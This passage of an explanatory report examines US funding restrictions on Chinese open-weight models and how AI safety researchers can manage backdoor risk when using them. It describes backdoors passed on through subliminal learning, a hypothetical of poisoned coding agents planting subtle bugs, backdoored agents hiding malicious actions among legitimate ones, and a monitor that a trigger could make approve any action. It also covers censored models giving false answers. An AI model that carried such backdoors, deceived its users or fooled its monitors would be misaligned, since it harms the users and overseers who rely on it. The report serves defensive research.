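China could also restrict access to its models. Beijing has reportedly considered such limits, and it could impose them through its existing list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to that list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

If Beijing required permission to publish weights, Moonshot might have to offer its next model only through an API, and foreign researchers could not self-host it.

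## What research funders and universities restrict

A researcher in the United States can legally download Qwen but may be unable to use it on a particular project, because grants can carry conditions that don't apply to the general public. In 2026 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, which fund much of the country's academic computing research, both announced tighter limits on dealings with listed foreign organisations. Neither appears to have said publicly whether those limits cover model weights, so universities have had to interpret the rules themselves.

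### The Defense Department's decision matrix

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, uses a decision matrix to screen proposals for fundamental research. Fundamental research is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, which includes most academic work on AI safety. The 2026 matrix bars universities from using the department's money for fundamental research "in collaboration with, or using equipment from," an organisation on any of 13 government lists (Department of War, 2026). The 2025 matrix referred to only four lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*.

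Congress required only part of this. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 defence act limits funding for collaboration with organisations on the 1286 list, one of the 13 lists. According to the matrix, the wider ban, including the part about equipment, comes from the department's own memoranda, so the department could presumably narrow it without a new law. An assistant secretary can waive the section 215 limit for an individual grant or contract if that serves national security. It is less clear whether the waiver could also allow the use of banned equipment.

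The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026) reports that defence officials confirmed that the equipment ban applies to projects, not whole universities, and said that it covers future awards. A laboratory could therefore keep a banned device for privately funded work. The new matrix took effect by 8 May 2026.

The department also requires steps to reduce the risk if a key member of the project has published with someone from a listed organisation in the past five years, though it says that co-authorship alone shouldn't lead to rejection. This could affect many AI researchers, because Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are on one of the lists and publish a great deal of machine-learning research. Illinois advises researchers to give the institution where a co-author did the work, because naming a listed organisation that a former student has since joined would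 count against the proposal.

### The National Science Foundation's policy

On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would stop funding research collaborations with listed organisations or their employees. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) explains that the lead researchers on an NSF project also may not hold a position at a listed organisation or receive research support from one. They and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. A knowingly or recklessly false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act.

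NSF said its existing safeguards were "not sufficient" and that matching the Defense Department's rules would reduce paperwork, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The match isn't exact. NSF's letter includes 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, and none of these summaries mentions a ban on equipment. Unlike the Defense Department, NSF hasn't defined "research collaboration", according to Steptoe.

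NSF planned to introduce the policy in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. In July, NSF official Rebecca Kaiser told the House Select Committee on China that the policy would first have to go through public comment (GovCIO Media, *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*). But by early September, NSF had begun applying the restrictions in some of its reviews of proposals and awards, according to *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026), a notice to researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln.

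John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, wants similar rules for every federal agency. The Senate version of a bill to do this, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would bar the use of federal research awards for "any research collaboration" with a listed organisation. This could cover open weights if Congress defined collaboration to include access to a company's software, but would not if the definition were limited to joint projects.

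### The main lists and the developers on them

Washburn names three of the 13 lists as the main ones. Congress and federal agencies created them for different purposes, and each has its own legal effects. UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, points out to its researchers that a funder can attach further restrictions to any of them.

The Pentagon's **1260H list** names what it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. At first, being listed mainly hurt a company's reputation, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), but Congress has since attached restrictions. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) reports that since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has generally been barred from buying goods, services or technology directly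 from listed companies.

The Department of War's **1286 list** names foreign institutions and talent-recruitment programmes that the department has found to threaten national security. According to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026), the law calls for a list of academic institutions that have engaged in malicious practices or work under military or intelligence agencies. The list therefore matters more to someone planning a joint paper with a Chinese university than to someone choosing a model.

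The Commerce Department's **Entity List** mainly restricts exports. A company needs a government licence to send advanced AI chips or other controlled technology to a listed organisation such as Z.ai. Downloading Z.ai's GLM model in the United States moves software in the other direction. However, the Defense Department includes the Entity List in its matrix, so the list also limits what the department's grants may pay for.

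The four main Chinese developers stand as follows:

| Developer | 1260H list, June 2026 | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Listed | Parent company not listed; a Singapore subsidiary added in November 2026 |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Not listed | Listed since January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed by mid-October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Not listed | Not listed by mid-October 2026 |

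Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which already includes Z.ai, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials listed the Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and six companies linked to the Singapore firm Megaspeed over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China.

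None of these restrictions depends on what is in the weights. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Pentagon's reasons for putting each company on the 1260H list. The Pentagon listed Alibaba for an indirect affiliation with the body that oversees China's state-owned companies and for ties to the industry ministry, and Tencent for an indirect affiliation with the People's Liberation Army. Baidu, Huawei and SenseTime, which also develop AI models, are on the list for similar reasons. In the notice, the Pentagon doesn't accuse any of the five of planting a backdoor.

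The lists also differ from section 1532, the law that bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon contract work. That law doesn't restrict Qwen or GLM unless the Secretary of Defense acts against them. Based on these three lists alone, the matrix covers dealings with Alibaba and Z.ai but not with DeepSeek. If both rules applied to a project and "equipment" included weights, Kimi might be the only one of the four families its researchers could use without special permission, though they would still have to check the other ten lists.

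### Do free weights count?

The Defense Department's definition of collaboration covers research identified in the proposal that the applicant will conduct with a listed organisation or its employees. It probably doesn't include downloading a model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and studying it without the company's involvement. If an Alibaba engineer helped design the experiments, the project would fall under the ban even if it used an American model.

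NSF's undefined term leaves more room for doubt. Steptoe advises universities to look at joint publications, visiting scholars and data sharing, all of which involve some contact between the two sides. NSF's separate ban on research support from listed organisations seems more likely to cover computing time or API credits that Alibaba gives to a particular researcher than model weights that anyone can download, though the policy may not make that distinction.

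"Equipment" is the hardest term to interpret. The matrix defines "entity" and "fundamental research" but not "equipment." The government's general grant rules define equipment as tangible property that lasts more than a year and costs more than a set amount, usually $10,000. Model weights that are free to download are intangible and cost nothing, so they clearly fall outside that definition. But the matrix doesn't cite the definition, and a cautious official could argue that a model running on a laboratory's computer presents the same kind of risk as a foreign-made device. Under that reading, the department would also have to decide whether a Qwen model fine-tuned by an American company still comes "from" Alibaba. Most new derivative models are built on Qwen, so the decision would affect a lot of research.

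A free download doesn't look like procurement either. The law behind the 1260H purchasing ban governs the Pentagon's own contracts, and a researcher who downloads Qwen accepts a licence but pays Alibaba nothing. Paying for Qwen through Alibaba's cloud service is riskier, because the matrix separately prohibits "funding of or to" a listed organisation, and grant money paid to Alibaba could easily fit that description. Running the same weights on an American company's servers would avoid paying Alibaba.

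Similarly, Steptoe thinks NSF's policy may not cover purchases of standard research tools from listed companies, but warns that NSF's reference to contracts could mean it does. Even then, a laboratory that downloaded free weights wouldn't have purchased anything.

No official answer on downloaded weights appears to be public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 while Z.ai was on the Entity List, but it did not do so under a Defense Department grant. The documents are best read as allowing researchers to self-host Qwen or GLM, though the equipment clause is the main reason for doubt. A group whose project depends on either model would be wise to name it in the proposal and ask the funding officer for a written answer before the award begins.

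### How universities have applied the rules

Washburn's notice, dated 2 September 2026, is stricter than what defence officials told Illinois. Nebraska researchers who have or expect Defense Department funding must immediately stop collaborating with listed organisations on defence-funded projects and stop using their equipment on those projects. They also must not buy anything new from those organisations. Illinois understood the equipment ban to apply only to future awards, so a researcher halfway through an old grant might have to replace a device at Nebraska but not at Illinois.

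Nebraska mentions software only in its advice to people with money from other federal agencies. It suggests planning ahead by looking for alternatives to listed organisations' "equipment, services, software and collaborations". That advice could cover Qwen, but it isn't a ban. Researchers without federal money may buy from a listed company if they have no workable or affordable alternative and first talk to their department and the university's compliance office. They shouldn't buy equipment or services from listed companies for shared facilities where federally funded work may take place.

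The advice on shared facilities could matter for AI research, because research groups often share a cluster of graphics processors. A privately funded group that stored Qwen on a shared cluster wouldn't be buying anything, so it wouldn't go against the wording of Nebraska's advice. But an administrator who wanted to keep federally funded projects well away from listed companies might still object.

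Michigan State University takes the broadest position of the three. In *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List* (2026), Krista Campeau, who heads its research security office, writes that the restrictions apply to equipment the university has already bought as well as to new purchases. She tells researchers who have defence funding, or plan to seek it, to move away from listed companies' "technologies, services, and equipment", and names Alibaba and Baidu. Taken literally, "technologies" includes Alibaba's Qwen models, but she doesn't mention model weights and may have been thinking of devices and cloud services. She also writes that the June update added about 188 organisations, whereas WilmerHale counts 65 additions and Cleary Trade Watch gives nearly 200 as the total on the list.

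Universities have good reason to read the rules broadly. A Michigan State professor who is wrongly told to replace Qwen loses some time, but if the university wrongly approves the model, it could lose an award or face a claim over a false certification. A university may therefore forbid a model that the funder allows.

### The order to stop using Claude

Nebraska's notice is much clearer about Anthropic, an American company based in San Francisco. It directs researchers who have or expect Defense Department funding to stop using any Anthropic AI platform, such as Claude. This order has nothing to do with China.

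The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk stems from a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access" to Claude, and Anthropic proposed limited exceptions, according to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When the talks stalled, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the formal designation, on 5 March, barred contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the military.

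The Pentagon appears to have used a law written to address sabotage. The law covers the risk that someone could interfere with a system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it (Mayer Brown, 2026). Before using this power, the Secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The dispute that Willkie describes was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, not about a backdoor in it.

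Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found that after the decision, federally funded laboratories and defence contractors were unsure whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the restriction applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Nebraska's summary likewise refers to use "in connection with DOD funding", but its instructions to researchers omit that limit and cover anyone who anticipates such funding. If the Pentagon acted against a Chinese developer, universities could similarly apply a narrow order more widely than its wording required.

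Defence-funded researchers at Nebraska are therefore clearly told not to use Claude, but have no clear guidance on whether they can run Qwen's weights. A university's list of forbidden products is not a reliable guide to a model's safety.

### Other agencies, funders and employers

At the July hearing, officials from the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) described further controls, none of which singled out AI models. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories use a risk matrix to identify sensitive areas of unclassified science before deciding who gets access. The department can also impose conditions on an award or refuse to fund it. NIH has changed how it pays foreign partners so that it can see more of how they use the money. A national laboratory's ordinary software rules could still restrict Qwen, so its staff would need to check them.

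Philanthropic foundations, British and European funders, and AI companies can set their own conditions. American grant rules affect the researchers they fund mainly when a project also takes US federal money. Otherwise, the employer's computer-security policy may matter more than the funder's terms.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for staff who want to download a model, doesn't exclude models by country. Much of it is standard advice on publishers, checksums, file formats and sandboxes. Under the checklist, staff should also avoid re-uploaded copies unless someone has separately validated them. This would slow down a group that wanted one of Unsloth's compressed Kimi models.

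Before approving a model, Oxford staff must be able to trace where it came from and "what it was trained on", and if they can't, they should not proceed. Applied strictly, this would rule out Qwen, Kimi and most American open-weight models, because their developers keep the training data private. Elsewhere in the checklist, staff need only consider whether undisclosed data creates a risk, so Oxford probably doesn't intend to ban all these models.

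The checklist also requires structured tests for problems such as jailbreaks and leaks of sensitive data. Its advice to restrict network access and keep logs where the model can't alter them would probably help more against a hidden backdoor.

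## Should safety researchers limit their use of Chinese weights?

A researcher whose funder and university allow Qwen still has to decide what to use it for. For most safety research, it makes more sense to limit what the model can do than to avoid it because of its origin. A model that only supplies numbers for a graph can do much less damage than one that has the password to a code repository.

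A backdoor could harm systems, for example by stealing credentials or planting malicious code. A hidden behaviour in the model could also lead a researcher to publish false findings. Isolating the machine prevents most harm to systems but does not protect the findings.

| Task | What a backdoor could damage | How likely the trigger is to appear | Proportionate precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations on an isolated machine | Findings | Unlikely for a rare phrase, likely for a date or the topic under study | No network connection; a second model family for general claims |
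| Fine-tuning for a behavioural experiment | Findings, and other people's systems if the group releases the model | More likely if the experiment varies dates, names or settings | A control model trained on neutral data; a second family |
| Generating training data or grades | Findings, and any model trained on the output | Depends on the material | Teacher and student from different families; a second grader |
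| Writing code others will run | Other people's systems | Fairly likely, since file names and comments can contain it | Independent review, or another model |
| Acting as an agent with credentials | The laboratory's own systems | Likely, since an outsider can supply it | Narrow, short-lived credentials and a check on every action, or another model |

### How far a trigger can distort a result

Rare triggers are the hardest for auditors to detect, but they barely change an experiment's averages or a benchmark score. A trigger phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 prompts can shift a refusal rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A date trigger can have a larger effect because many programs add the date to every prompt.

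A backdoor most threatens a finding when its trigger appears in only one of the conditions being compared. Researchers who study whether models behave differently when tested often vary the date, the employer's name or a word such as "deployment". If one of these were the trigger, the backdoor would look exactly like the effect they hoped to find. Experiments on very rare failures are also vulnerable, because the whole result may be a single strange answer in 1,000.

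### Reading activations and fine-tuning

A group that studies how Qwen represents negation might run a fixed set of sentences through the model and save the activations. Nobody acts on the model's output, so a backdoor can't reach other systems. The main risk is that the group mistakes a quirk of Alibaba's training for a general property of language models.

Fine-tuning weakens some hidden behaviours and leaves others intact, so it can change a hidden behaviour along with the one being studied. For example, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning censored Qwen models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of chat questions and answers, made them more truthful about sensitive Chinese topics. Researchers who didn't know about the censorship might conclude that chat training makes models honest. Casademunt and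 colleagues think that may be true, but that the training may also just have weakened the censorship.

When a group releases a fine-tuned model, it also releases any hidden behaviour that survived the fine-tuning. Ito and Takaguchi found in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (2025) that some models Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. A group that releases a model should therefore name the base model prominently.

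### Subliminal learning and training data

Derivatives can also inherit behaviour from a model's output. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

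1. Tell the teacher, in its system prompt, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, note that Cloud's team reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but found it in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model only for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

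The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adjusts them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the adjustment can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats. A student with all its weights free to change named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with a rank-1 adapter. The cheaper method, which a small laboratory is likely to choose, therefore passed on the trait more strongly.

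Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile side effect of LoRA that worked best at middling ranks. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened steadily as rank rose. They also found that full fine-tuning could transmit the trait, given far more data. But Nief and colleagues had other evidence of fragility. In one of their tests, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in about 13% without it.

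The same process that transmits a harmless trait, such as a favourite animal, can also transmit a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher with 9 billion weights to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The teacher then produced lists of numbers, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained on 90,000 of these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. They never answered in French on other prompts.

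The researchers gave the backdoor favourable conditions. They kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, and they trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it chose. Training on the numbers alone took 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17%. The result shows that reading or filtering the training data can't guarantee safety, but not that the danger is common in practice.

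### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud's team found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and concluded that lists of numbers carry a trait only between models built on the same base. Dubiński and colleagues found the same when they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. Training on its answers to unrelated questions raised another Qwen model's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but left Nvidia's Nemotron at 9.5%, about where it started.

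*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a teacher model to love owls shifts its activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, so one model's numbers transfer the shift poorly to another. Steering vectors can't be the whole explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues' student models learned skills that no single steering vector fully reproduced.

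Later work has weakened the shared-base rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many preferred the teacher's favorite animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. Between Pythia and OLMo, two families with different architectures, only 14% did, and the median increase among them was 2.5 points.

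When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities while writing their own text, the trait passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In one pair, the trait almost disappeared when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, so part of the signal was less hidden than it looked. Most of these models were very small and had no chat training, so the percentages may not hold for Qwen or Kimi.

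Ordinary text also transfers preferences between model families more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model's filtered answers to everyday instructions passed its preferences to unrelated models. Follow-up work found that people and AI judges could often still detect the preferences in the filtered text.

A laboratory that uses a Chinese model to generate training data should therefore train a student from a different model family, use the teacher's text rather than its output probabilities, and compare the student with one trained on another teacher's answers. The comparison matters because data from a Chinese model can have unexpected effects even on another Chinese model. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with DeepSeek's answers to the same questions, training on them made Qwen less honest about sensitive topics.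 The cause might have been DeepSeek's censorship carrying over or the style of its answers.

Using Qwen to grade essays about Taiwan could bias a study's results, because every essay contains a possible trigger. Researchers can check for this by having a model from another family grade a sample and looking for disagreements that cluster around a topic. People should also grade some answers, without knowing which model or condition produced them.

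### Code and credentials

Safety groups often publish their evaluation tools, and other laboratories run those tools with their own passwords and API keys. A flaw in one of these tools can spread much further than a bad result in a paper.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning the training data of a leading AI company, whose coding agents then write much of America's code. The agents add subtle bugs only when they recognise American software, and rarely enough that the bugs pass for ordinary mistakes. Refusing to use Chinese models would not prevent this attack. Having someone review released code as if a stranger had written it would be better protection, and ordinary mistakes in AI-written code are reason enough to do so.

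An agent with credentials needs the strictest limits because it can do harm before anyone reads its work. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people tend to approve each action at first, then switch to automatic approval once they trust the agent. The backdoored agents in their study would exploit this well, because 95–97% of the malicious actions accompanied a legitimate one the user had asked for.

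The laboratory should give an agent credentials that work only for the task and expire soon, and have separate software check every action. It should do this for American models as well. If the credentials have to be powerful, it is reasonable to avoid a Chinese model, because the drawbacks of using an alternative are usually small compared with the harm from a breach.

### When a second model family exposes a hidden behaviour

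Repeating an experiment on a second model family exposes a hidden behaviour if only one of the models has it and the prompts activate it. The second model must be independent of the first. If the first is a Qwen model, a different size of Qwen may share the behaviour, and so may a Western product built on Qwen or an unrelated model trained on the same poisoned web pages.

OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is a useful choice because its developers publish the training data. If Qwen and OLMo behave differently, the group can at least search OLMo's data for the words that seem to matter, which it can't do with Qwen's.

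Different results from two models don't prove that either has a backdoor. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1, and nobody suspects a backdoor in that case. Testing a third model family can help identify which model is the exception. Matching results are more informative, because a backdoor in Qwen is unlikely to explain a result that also appears in OLMo.

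### Studying the suspect behaviour itself

Researchers testing methods for exposing deception usually have to train a model to deceive first, and this artificial behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Casademunt and colleagues realised that censored Chinese models offer a more natural test. These models often give false answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

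The team generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and chose 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They collected more than 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored American model, and verified them with another model. They then tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

Several simple methods drew out more of the truth:

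- **Plain text completion.** The researchers dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer.
- **Examples.** They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Honesty training.** They fine-tuned the model on examples of honest behaviour that had nothing to do with China.

With ten attempts at each question, honesty training raised the share of facts that appeared in the smaller model's answers from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't contain those facts, so they must already have been in the model's weights. Plain text completion and examples also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method stopped all the false answers.

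Having the model write the user's next message had exposed secrets in artificially trained models, but here it made the answers less honest. A team that had used only artificial models would have overrated this method.

The researchers also tried to detect false answers. They showed a Qwen model its own answer as though another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini. When they directly asked the Qwen model to confess, it did so more often after true answers than after false ones.

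The researchers knew which topics to ask about, so their methods may do little against an unknown trigger. But Qwen's behaviour on those topics gives auditors a real case to practise on, and a laboratory that refused to run Qwen couldn't use it.

### The case for wider limits

Some safety groups are more attractive targets than an ordinary university laboratory because they may hold details of unpublished security flaws or dangerous capabilities, or have confidential access to a company's next model. An intelligence service might use a backdoor to get these even if it wouldn't use one against ordinary academic research. Such a group has good reason to keep Chinese models off any machine that can access the sensitive material, even if it uses them elsewhere.

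Research output can also end up in deployed systems. A monitor that begins as an experiment may later control which actions a company's agents can take. If it runs on a Qwen model with a backdoor, an attacker who knows the trigger could get it to approve any action. This possibility already matters to anyone who deploys Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor with the Qwen model they recommend.

Dependence on Chinese weights is a slower problem. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) warns that the Chinese government's support for open models may not continue. If the releases ended, a field that worked only on Qwen would have trouble, because safety findings about a two-year-old model may not apply well to current ones.

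### The cost of giving them up

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that open models support important work that researchers can't do with closed ones, including interpretability and auditing. Nearly 90% of the papers in its sample had authors at academic institutions, so much of the research hindered by a limit on Chinese weights would probably be at universities.

American substitutes are adequate for many experiments, but not all. The Chinese GLM-5.2 was probably ahead of American open models in June, although Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026. Researchers studying how the most capable open models behave, or whether a safety method still works on them, may have to use a Chinese model.

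A broad limit would also leave fewer people able to find a backdoor. University researchers and trainees did the activation-matching audit of Qwen and much of the work on censorship, and they needed the weights to do it. Since scanners are still unreliable, losing skilled auditors would weaken detection.

On balance, the arguments for limiting the use of Chinese weights are convincing for sensitive machines, released code and powerful agents, but much weaker for offline research. Researchers' dependence on Qwen is a reason to use other model families alongside it, which also makes findings more reliable, but not a reason to stop using it.

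### One laboratory's decision

A hypothetical university group wants to know whether training a model on customer-service conversations makes it more likely to hide its own mistakes. The private foundation funding the work has no rule against Chinese models. The group wants to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, read its activations, publish a testing tool and use an agent to schedule the experiments.

The group first checks the download and puts Qwen on a server with no internet connection. It uses Google's Gemma to write the training conversations, so that the teacher and student models come from different families, then fine-tunes both Qwen and OLMo on them. Qwen and an American model grade the answers, and two group members grade 300 by hand without knowing which model wrote them.

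Before training, both models conceal 10% of their mistakes. Afterwards, Qwen conceals 31% and OLMo 14%. For a backdoor to explain the whole 17-point gap, its trigger would have to appear in at least 17% of the test prompts. That rules out a rare phrase and leaves only a few possible triggers, such as the date, the words "customer service" and Qwen's default system prompt.

The group removes each in turn, and only removing the system prompt matters. Without it, Qwen's rate falls to 15%. A backdoor could explain the drop, but so could the group's own training, which used the same prompt. When the group trains a new copy with a different prompt, the concealment appears with the new prompt and mostly disappears with Alibaba's. The group's training created the dependence, so a backdoor from Alibaba is a poor explanation.

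Qwen and OLMo still differ, so the group repeats the final experiment on Llama. Llama conceals 27%, which makes OLMo look like the exception. The group reports all three results, the exact versions and the system prompts, and claims only that the effect appears in some model families. The extra runs took just a few days of computing time because the group ran its early experiments on Qwen alone and added the other families only for the result it meant to publish.

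The group doesn't let Qwen write the testing tool, since other laboratories will run it and an American coding model costs little for such a small job. A member who didn't work on the code still reviews it. The scheduling agent also runs on a model other than Qwen, and its key can only submit jobs and expires each night.

A year later, a hospital asks to use the fine-tuned Qwen model to flag mistakes in its AI system. The group's earlier decision doesn't cover this use, because patients would depend on the model's answers and the test prompts may look nothing like the hospital's records. The group offers to rebuild the tool on OLMo and test it on those records first.
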